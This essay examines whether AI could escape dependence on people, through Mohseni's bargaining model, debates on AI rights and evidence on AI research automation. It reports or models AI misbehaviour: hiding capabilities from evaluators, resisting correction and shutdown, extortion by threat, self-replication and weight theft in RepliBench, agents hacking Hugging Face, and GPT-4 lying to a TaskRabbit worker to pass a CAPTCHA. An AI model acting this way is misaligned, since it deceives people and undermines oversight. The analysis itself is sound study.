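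Governments may depend even more on AI investment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Still, a government that expects a recession if data centre construction stops has reason to treat AI companies gently, even if they pay little tax.

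OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. These sums are tiny compared with the election spending, and they don't measure what the company got in return.

### Could AI talk people out of responding?

Citizens who can remove a government may not do so if AI persuades them that nothing is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both made more difference than tailoring the arguments to the individual. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their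 claims less accurate.

These results suggest that whoever trains a widely used chatbot could shift public opinion without knowing much about each user. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and discussed an issue the researchers had chosen. A voter at home can end the chat, listen to the other side or ask a rival chatbot. The risk is greater if most people rely on a few chatbots whose owners have the same interest, as they might on how heavily to tax AI companies, for example.

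Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If AI companies tried to win Americans over to AI in 2026, the exit poll suggests they failed.

### Laws that bind AI companies

Several governments have passed laws against the companies' wishes, or at least without waiting for their agreement. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

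American states have passed AI laws without waiting for Congress. In September 2025, California required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December. The California law carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, compared with the $25 million that Brockman alone gave to Leading the Future. The law's main effect may be to give regulators and the public information they need to notice exploitation.

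In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Much of the industry wanted a federal ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one from a budget bill. Five months later, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. People who win a vote on AI regulation may therefore still have to defend the result against their own government.

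Some companies ask for regulation. Anthropic endorsed the 2025 California law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act.

AI companies that call for regulation may be sincere, but regulation could also benefit them. Suppose complying with a law costs any developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. The law would protect the large company from a competitor, and with fewer competitors it could charge its customers more. The California law gives less reason for this suspicion, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. One test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports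 rules that would cost it more than its rivals, and still supports them when legislators write the details.

### Signs that citizens can no longer respond

One failed bill would not show that citizens had lost the ability to respond, since legislatures reject popular bills for many reasons. Better evidence would come from attempts to use a defence that has worked before:

| Defence | What would show that it had failed |
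|---|---|
| Elections | Voters replace one governing party with another several times, but policy on AI stays the same even where large majorities of both parties' voters want a change |
| Law enforcement | A company ignores a fine or an order, and the government gives in because it cannot function without the company's systems |
| Strikes and tax | A long general strike hardly affects public revenue or services |
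| Public information | Journalists and researchers can no longer find out what AI systems do, except from the companies or the government |

None of these had clearly happened in the United States or the EU by November 2026. American voters had changed who controls Congress, but the new members had not yet had time to change the law. Miller and colleagues quote one senator promising technology executives so many subpoenas that new forests will have to be planted. Subpoenas would show that Congress can still demand information, but a federal law that the largest companies opposed, followed by a penalty that one of them paid, would be considerably stronger evidence that the government can still constrain them.

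Political capture might show up in government accounts before it shows up in elections. Taxes on company profits supplied about 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies' share of revenue rose towards oil's share in those two countries while the share from wages fell, citizens would be losing leverage even if every election was still free, though they could still use their votes to respond.

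## From partner to competitor: a bargaining model

Citizens lose leverage when their government no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, people as a whole would lose leverage over AI if AI systems no longer needed human work, and parasitic AI systems could then become competitors. A parasite needs its host alive, so AI systems that lived off people, or the owners of those systems, would have a reason to keep people fed and working, but they would lose that reason if the systems became competitors.

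Aydin Mohseni's preprint of November 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how the relationship between humans and AI could change from one kind to another. "The AI" stands for all the AI systems in use, and its preferences are shorthand for what those systems reliably do, whether or not they feel or want anything. The model requires only two sides that affect each other and a division of resources that depends on what each would have if they stopped cooperating, so it can apply even if the two sides never actually negotiate.

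### What each side gets

The two sides divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources helps people less than the last. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632.

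AI makes resources more productive. If it raises *s* to 5, people need a share of only 0.2 to match their baseline, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. The AI could then take four-fifths of the world's resources and leave people as well off as they were before it existed.

The AI's output depends on its capability κ, the amount it produces per unit of resources, and its independence θ, the fraction of that output it could still produce without people. In this example, human labour, institutions and infrastructure need a 0.1 share of resources to keep going. If people's share *x* is at least 0.1, the AI produces κ(1 − *x*). If it is less, the AI produces only θκ(1 − *x*).

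The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff. The weight on the human payoff is the AI's alignment, α, which is 0 if the AI does not care about people and 1 if it cares about nothing else.

If cooperation breaks down, people lose a fraction δ of their baseline. When δ is 0.5, their disagreement point is 0.316. An AI could cause a loss this large without war, by outbidding people for farmland and electricity.

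### How long trade can keep people above their baseline

An AI with no alignment, a capability of 10 and an independence of 0.5 could produce 5 by using all the resources without people. If it gives people a share of 0.2, it produces 8, so it gains from the deal while people match their baseline. If people get a slightly larger share, both sides gain.

An AI with an independence of 0.9 would produce 9 on its own, so it would refuse the same deal. In general, it will not give people more than 1 − θ, the fraction of its output that depends on them. People need 0.2 of the output, so trade can keep them above their baseline only while θ is below 0.8.

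This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI a hundred times as capable would produce 500 alone and 800 with people, so its reason to cooperate would be proportionally the same. So a mediocre AI that needed nobody could not be a good partner, but an extremely capable one could be if it still needed people to build its chips.

People also have leverage if they can do damage, for instance by cutting off a data centre's power. Suppose they could destroy 30 units of output. If a fully independent AI could produce 100, it would give up as much as 30 per cent of the resources to prevent this, which is more than people need. If it could produce 1,000, it would give up only 3 per cent. This kind of leverage therefore shrinks as AI grows more capable, unless people's ability to do damage grows as fast. Mohseni does not count this arrangement as mutualism, because the AI would do better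 without people. If anything, people would be the parasites, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

### An AI that needs people can still exploit them

A deal that benefits both sides may exist without being the deal they reach. Mohseni uses a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, in a later version that allows for unequal bargaining power. The agreed share maximises

(human payoff − human disagreement point)^(1 − *p*) × (AI payoff − AI disagreement point)^*p*

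where *p* is the AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. It stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. The human baseline does not appear in the formula. Bargaining guarantees people their disagreement point and nothing more.

These are the results for an AI with no alignment and an independence of 0.5:

| AI's bargaining power | What people lose in a breakdown | Human share | Human payoff |
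|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to people's | Half their baseline | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Nearly all | Half their baseline | 0.10 | 0.393 |
| Nearly all | Nothing | 0.20 | 0.632 |

With equal bargaining power, people end up above their baseline of 0.632 and the relationship is mutualistic. They fall below the baseline once the AI's bargaining power exceeds about 0.64. When the AI holds nearly all the power, it gives people only the 0.1 that keeps them working, and they accept because this leaves them with 0.393, while refusing would leave them with 0.316. The AI then produces nearly twice what it could alone, while people are about 38 per cent below their baseline. This fits the definition of parasitism, although Mohseni does not call it that, because the AI needs people, gains from them and leaves them worse off than if it did not exist.

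In the last row, people could go back to their old lives without losing anything, so even an AI with all the bargaining power has to match the baseline. They are in the same position as a firm whose staff have kept up their skills.

High productivity can also protect people. If AI raised *s* to 20, people would need a share of only 0.05 to match their baseline. An AI that had to give them 0.1 to keep them working would leave them with a payoff of 0.86, however hard it bargained. But the model holds the share needed to keep people working fixed, and in reality it would probably fall as resources became more productive.

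To see how the conditions interact, Mohseni followed one path along which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, along with the harm a breakdown would do to people. People fell below their baseline when the AI could produce only about a third of its output without them, although a deal that was good for both sides remained possible until it could produce two-thirds. Across 16,384 combinations of settings, such a deal was possible in 62 per cent of cases, but people and the AI reached one without any alignment in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

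### When the AI needs nobody

At an independence of 1, the AI could have used every unit of resources left to people. An AI with no alignment then offers people nothing, and they fall to their disagreement point, from 0.393 to 0.316 in the example.

The fall is much larger if people would lose nine-tenths of their baseline in a breakdown. The parasitic AI would still leave them with 0.393, because it needs them to work, while the independent AI would leave them with 0.063. A parasite's need for its host gives the host some protection, so premise 5 could leave people in more danger than the first four premises together.

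People can then match their baseline only if the AI cares about them. Giving them a share of 0.2 lowers the AI's output by 0.2κ and raises the human payoff by 0.632. The AI prefers this to giving them nothing only if α × 0.632 exceeds (1 − α) × 0.2κ. Its alignment, α, must therefore be at least 0.76 when κ is 10 and at least 0.97 when κ is 100. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, these minimums rise to 0.84 and 0.98.

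The 0.97 alignment figure depends on the units in which the model measures the two payoffs, so it does not mean that the AI is 97 per cent good. The main result is that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, because the AI gives up more and more output by sparing the same resources. This result assumes that the value an AI gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to what people get from them, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals.

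An AI might also care about a stand-in for human welfare, such as users' ratings. In the model, an AI with an alignment of 0.9 towards a measure that is only half faithful to people's real payoff behaves like one with an alignment of 0.82. By that standard, the AI in the example would pass at κ = 10 and fail at κ = 100.

### Promises from a partner that is growing stronger

People who foresee this might stop AI development while they still can. Suppose they have a payoff of 0.70 today and expect 0.316 once AI is independent. They would halt development even if more capable AI could have given them 0.80 and multiplied its own output. Both sides would prefer that future, but the AI cannot credibly promise it because nothing would hold it to its word once it no longer needed people. Political scientists similarly explain some wars as attacks by a declining power that does not trust a rising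 one to keep today's terms.

A binding commitment would solve the problem. Mohseni argues that people should establish one while they still have leverage, since a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater power. The commitment would also have to bind an AI that might eventually outwit whoever enforced it.

A moderately aligned AI can make the problem worse. In one calculated example, people halted development even though both sides would have gained from continuing. This happened in 65 per cent of cases with no alignment and in 86 per cent with an alignment of 0.8. The more aligned AI treated people better at first, so people had more to lose. These halts disappeared only at an alignment of just over 0.995.

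People also need to know how capable an AI is before they can decide whether to stop it. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and continuing is worth 10 to the AI. If hiding its abilities subtracts 2 whether or not it is caught, and evaluators catch it 30 per cent of the time, the AI gets 5 on average by hiding them and nothing by being honest. A well-aligned AI that expected to do good would hide its abilities too, so people could not treat concealment as proof of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on capability alone.

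### Leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint

AI could depend heavily on human work while the people who do it have no leverage. Suppose it needs engineers, and either of two identical countries can supply them. If one country asks for a payoff of 0.6, the other can offer its engineers for 0.55. They undercut each other until both ask for 0.316, their disagreement point.

The two countries could hold out for more by bargaining together, as a trade union does for its members. A single supplier of something irreplaceable could also hold out for more. Some researchers want governments to control AI through chips and data centres, which are hard to replace, but whoever controlled the chips and data centres would then have the leverage. Mohseni calculated an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stayed above its baseline without any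 alignment until the AI's independence passed 0.92. When independence was 0.5, everybody else needed an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs.

Part of that gap comes from the settings, because Mohseni gave the rest of the population less bargaining power and a higher cost of conflict than the small group. With the small group's settings, the rest also needed no alignment at an independence of 0.5. But a large population whose members can easily replace one another probably would have less bargaining power. The average payoff could therefore be above the baseline while most people were below it.

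By contrast, if several AI systems need the same people, competition between them raises the human share, but only up to 1 − θ. When independence (θ) is 0.85, that limit is 0.15, which is less than people need. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party instead of competing.

### Would people still have well-paid work?

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at all of them. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay he reposted in 2026, he imagines a fixed amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medical work or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. The computing power is still better used for engineering, with the medical work left to the human doctor, because using it for medicine would mean giving up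 the $2,000.

Economists call this comparative advantage. The human doctor is worse at both jobs but gives up less by practising medicine than the AI would. Smith thinks this would still hold with more computing power, because a richer society would keep finding valuable uses for it.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to AI's output. If people added 5 per cent, they would still have work to do, but the AI would give them a share of at most 0.05, a quarter of what they need in the example. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes a similar point about wages: people could keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks and still earn a fraction of what they earn now. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough.

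Smith's argument needs something that limits AI without limiting people. Computing power does this because people do not run on it, but people need energy and land too. Smith concedes that if AI's owners could turn energy into more and more AI, they might bid the price of energy so high that people could not afford food. He thinks most governments would step in, and that the cost of chip factories may limit AI long before energy does. In his introduction to the 2026 version, he says the real economic danger is that AI will take too much land and energy, not that people will lose their jobs, and he favours some legal limit on data centres.

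Smith and Mohseni reach different conclusions, but both think people could be in serious trouble if AI competed with them for resources and nothing held it back. Smith expects that either the difficulty of making chips or a government would hold AI back.

### Could an AI leave people alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lost influence, they would become easier to harm, but there would also be less reason to harm them. Few people today have a reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who are in nobody's way. An AI might still harm people without meaning to, as people harm wild animals by clearing their land, but Barnett thinks this unlikely because people, unlike animals, can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities. AIs might also adopt rules that protect weaker parties, since any of them could one day be weaker than a newer model.

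Mohseni accepts part of this. If AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, a breakdown leaves people's baseline intact. The relationship is then no longer mutualistic, but it does no harm. Independence turns AI into a competitor only if it also wants the same resources as people.

An AI would have less reason to want more resources if its goals could be satisfied. It could stop after making a million paperclips if that was all it needed, rather than always having a use for another steelworks. Growth in human productivity might also help. In the model, if productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the alignment that people need from an AI with all the bargaining power stops rising. Starting from a productivity of 5 and a capability of 10, it would stay at 0.84, which still requires the AI to care a lot about people.

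But even an AI with limited goals may resist correction. Mohseni finds that some alignment is always necessary if people value being able to correct the AI as well as having enough to live on. The better the oversight works, the more aligned the AI must be to accept it, because the oversight is more likely to stop it from achieving its goals.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Barnett's post that a peaceful bargain can be extortion. An AI that would profit from a pandemic could offer not to release one for a large payment. Both sides would prefer this deal to the pandemic, and the AI could later demand more. Barnett answered that even this would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much value overall, but he acknowledged that he had not fully defended that view.

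Barnett's answer is incomplete because a larger total does not determine how the two sides divide it. In the second row of the table, AI makes human resources five times as productive and produces far more than it could alone, yet people fall below their baseline. Barnett could still be right if the gains were so large that even a tiny share made people rich, or if people could refuse a bad deal without losing much.

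### Would legal rights or shared law protect people?

A different proposal is to give AI systems some of the rights that companies have. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first consider artificial general intelligence that the law treats as property. If such a system had the wrong goals, its owner would prefer to switch it off or retrain it, and the system, expecting this, would have a reason to resist. In their model, each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

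They argue that a legal right not to be switched off would not help much, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable, and because any benefit to the AI would be a loss to people. They propose giving AI the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then, for example, sell people a cancer treatment in return for computing power. Courts could enforce millions of small sales, though not a peace treaty between people and AI, and the prospect of more sales would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

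Suppose trade with people brings an AI 10 a year, and it values all future trade at 20 times that, or 200. It would not give up that trade to seize human property worth 100. If human work becomes less useful and trade brings only 2 a year, future trade is worth 40, and seizing the property is worth more. Mohseni's reply is that the rights support peace only while trade with people is worth more than taking what they have. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think, and they do not claim that rights would remove every danger. As Mohseni notes, they set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

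AI property rights would also undermine Smith's argument, which assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. One of his remaining worries is that AI will successfully demand ownership of its own means of production. An AI that owned data centres and kept its earnings could spend those earnings on land and energy.

Giving an AI rights need not remove people's ability to switch it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts often balance one right against another, and that a fair legal procedure could still allow people to shut down a dangerous system. In Mohseni's model, shutdown is one of the penalties people can impose on an AI, and it is the only leverage they have left once the AI is independent.

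In a 2009 essay that Mohseni discusses, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a law all parties accept matters more than whether machines share human values. Under such a law, people could live on income from what they own, as pensioners do. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had lost their leverage. If AI systems did, people would depend on those systems caring about them or about the law, so alignment would still be necessary.

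However, AI systems might want strong property law for their own sake. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes letting AI systems legally own property, argues that this would also protect them from each other, giving them a reason to keep supporting the system. That is an advantage over relying on their kindness. But a law can protect some owners and exclude others. European settlers in America enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from the people already living there.

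Byrnes also doubts that AIs would uphold rules as people do. He argues that most people want to fit in and disapprove of cheats, which makes it fairly easy to keep most police officers and judges honest. A society of AIs without those motives would need some other check on its enforcers. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks he and Barnett disagree mainly about how AI will develop. Barnett expects abilities to grow gradually and spread across many systems, which would make it harder for those systems to combine against people.

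### Horses, mitochondria and other unequal partners

Very unequal partners can stay together for a long time in nature. Mitochondria have lived inside larger cells for more than a billion years, and people have kept cattle for thousands. According to Mohseni, such relationships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one's work or controls the weaker one's reproduction.

The weaker partner may disappear when its work is no longer necessary. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work. Most of the horse and mule population of the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Smith notes that the horses' comparative advantage in pulling things did not save them. Their food had become cheaper, but they took up city land and human time that people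 could put to more profitable use.

The horse is a worrying but imperfect example for people, because horses did not own the stables, vote or write laws, and their owners decided how many would be born. The protist is reassuring in one respect, since nearly all other organisms with complex cells have kept some form of mitochondrion. But AI companies deliberately look for human work that machines could do, whereas evolution has no plan to replace a partner.

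If people survived because AI controlled their numbers and living conditions, they would be the domesticated partner. That could be comfortable, as it is for many pet cats, or miserable, as it is for hens in small cages, and neither animal gets to choose.

### What the model assumes

Mohseni's results show what follows from certain conditions, and he states that he has not shown the conditions themselves. As AI becomes more capable, he assumes that:

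- it becomes more independent of people, which might not happen if new kinds of work for people kept appearing;
- the damage people could do to it shrinks relative to what it can produce;
- it gains bargaining power;
- people lose more if cooperation breaks down.

The claim that AI would need near-perfect alignment also depends on the AI having insatiable goals. When Mohseni reran the 16,384 combinations with goals whose value did not grow with capability, none required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42 per cent before. A separate result on competition among AI systems depends on the assumption that systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster.

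The model may also understate what the AI would lose in a breakdown. In most of the results, people keep part of what they had while the AI produces as though it held all the resources. If people kept land and power stations that the AI could have used, it would lose something too. People who had to live without its technology after a breakdown would need to keep about 38 per cent of the resources to retain half their baseline payoff. In that case, even an independent AI with no alignment would do better by offering them 25 per cent of the resources and its technology than by accepting a breakdown, and the offer would put people above their baseline. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer less. How people fare without AI's help, and how much they could keep from it, may therefore matter as much as whether it needs them.

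## How much AI systems still need people

In Mohseni's main example, trade can keep people above their baseline only while AI depends on them for more than a fifth of its output. Nobody has measured that fraction for real AI systems, and it would depend on how long people were absent. If everyone stopped work tonight, most data centres would run until the grid failed, and then perhaps for another day or two on diesel generators. To keep running for a year, AI would need millions of people.

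### What AI systems run on

| Need | Who supplies it now | What machines already do | What AI would need to manage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and elsewhere | Much of the work inside a chip factory | Robots that can build and repair the factory's machines |
| Power | Utilities, fuel companies, turbine makers | Balance supply and demand | Robots that can build power plants and mend lines |
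| Buildings | Construction firms and electricians | Little of the work on site | Robots that can cope with a building site |
| Maintenance | Technicians | Detect faults and work around them | Robots that can replace broken parts |
| Research | AI companies' staff | Much of the coding, little of the planning | AI that can choose projects and judge results |
| Money | Customers and investors | Some selling and bookkeeping | Trade among companies that AI runs |
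| Legal permission | Governments, courts and owners | Draft documents | Property rights, or a way to defy the law |

AI systems also learn from new human writing, though synthetic data may reduce that need.

Chips would probably be the hardest item to replace. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced ones. It relies on machines with more than 100,000 parts each, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. Experienced workers carry much of the necessary skill in their heads. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. It had blamed a delay on a shortage of skilled workers and flown in technicians from Taiwan.

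If chip production stopped, AI would take years to run short of computing power. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59 per cent would still work after five years. Other breakdowns matter sooner. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, but software cannot physically remove a dead chip from a rack.

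AI companies get their money from customers and investors. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. This revenue pays for more computing power, which makes AI more capable, but AI still depends on people and firms that can afford to buy it.

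Legal permission may require very few people. Although an AI system cannot own a data centre, a company can, and the company needs only one person willing to sign on its behalf. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might even allow software to control a company with no human members. Even then, a government could cut off the data centre's power.

### Research at twice the speed

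Research is changing fastest of the seven needs. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which researchers used mainly as an assistant.

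Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

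Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had described the model as far from replacing the company's researchers. It also said that Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. This is compatible with METR's finding. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.72 times the old one, which is short of a doubling. METR also counted newer models that Anthropic had not released.

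METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How far the research would get without researchers

Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered the polls very weak evidence and had already advised Anthropic in May to survey more people and reword its questions (METR, 2026).

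Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, a 12-fold acceleration of research would be hard to achieve. Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project, and choosing experiments and interpreting results takes the other half. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 54 per cent as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. If the coding took no time, the factor would still be only 2. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

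If the researchers in this example left, nobody would do the other half of the project and progress would stop. AI can therefore double the speed of research while having almost no independence in it. An AI system that did everything itself at half the speed of a human team would not speed up research, but it would be far more independent.

Anthropic's index of research automation comes closer to measuring independence, with a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none of the work reached AL5.

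The index is a prototype, and Anthropic used its own models to rate records of its own work. Even a perfectly accurate rating would not show whether the work still left to people is routine or essential. In a reply to METR that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relays METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

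OpenAI has published similar figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends a day on a useless experiment raises it too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

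People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. At Anthropic, agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

An AI agent that is waiting for a person may be unable to continue, or it may only lack permission. The first kind of dependence lasts until someone builds a better model, but a manager can end the second in an afternoon by dropping the rule that a person must approve each step.

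### Copying itself and getting by

An AI system that could copy itself to new computers would be harder to switch off. Success rates on simplified tests of this ability rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. RepliBench, a set of tests the institute published in 2025, divides the process into obtaining computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best models at the time could rent computers from a cloud company and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use and to keep a copy running reliably.

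Current models would presumably do better, since these results are at least a year old. But passing separate tests in a laboratory is easier than completing the whole sequence while a company and the police are trying to stop it.

In 2026, AI agents went beyond laboratory tests and accessed outside systems without permission. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also shut down the service its agents trained on, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

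These incidents show that agents can obtain resources nobody gave them, and that developers may find out only afterwards. They are poor evidence that AI could survive without people. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them. Even if they had escaped permanently, they would have needed computers that other people powered and repaired. In 1988, the Morris worm copied itself onto thousands of computers without anyone's help, but like any other program, it still depended on people to keep those computers running.

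A company may also be able to restrict a dangerous model without losing much. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power it devoted to Astra-class models in the analysed training work fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models made up about 85 per cent of the drop. This makes restrictions easier for the company to accept, but it also means restricting one model does little to slow AI research as a whole.

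### Shops, hired hands and robots

An AI system that earned its own money would depend less on investors. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, but it gave too many discounts and sold metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly avoided losses. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* still talked the AI running a similar shop in their newsroom into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation.

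People at Andon Labs restocked the shelves. An agent with money can pay almost anyone for that kind of help. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had helped the model, but the test showed that a physical or legal obstacle won't necessarily stop an AI system that can find one willing person, though the system would still depend on people as a group.

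Robots could eventually replace the hired workers. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024. That is roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most repeat a fixed movement in a space engineers have set up for them. At a factory in Japan, Fanuc has used robots to build other robots for weeks at a time without supervision, but people design the robots, supply the parts and fix what breaks.

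General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW factory. The work was useful, but it was a single task in a controlled setting, and the numbers come from the company itself. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that a remote human operator could guide through chores it did not know. Repairing a chip factory would be much harder than loading parts or doing household chores.

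### Why dependence may last

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners redesigned buildings and retrained workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous and companies can learn only from real-world experience. They also expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

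Their argument about slow adoption applies better to industry than to AI research. AI companies are the first users of their own models and can put a new one to work the day it finishes training. A coding agent's mistake usually wastes some computing time, whereas a mistake in a power station can kill someone. The Anthropic figures, in which Claude's share of the lead went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, are hard to reconcile with slow adoption inside AI companies, but we can't infer from them how fast a utility or a chip factory would change.

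Dependence could also last because people choose to keep it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the weekend OpenAI released its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### How it could end quickly

The case that AI's need for people could fall quickly starts with AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some observers expect shorter timelines. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report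 puts full self-improvement less than a year away, although the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion. Extrapolation is also riskier than usual here, because the last tasks that people do may be the hardest to automate. Under Amdahl's law, research could keep accelerating as AI took over the coding, then slow down once only the choice of experiments was left to people.

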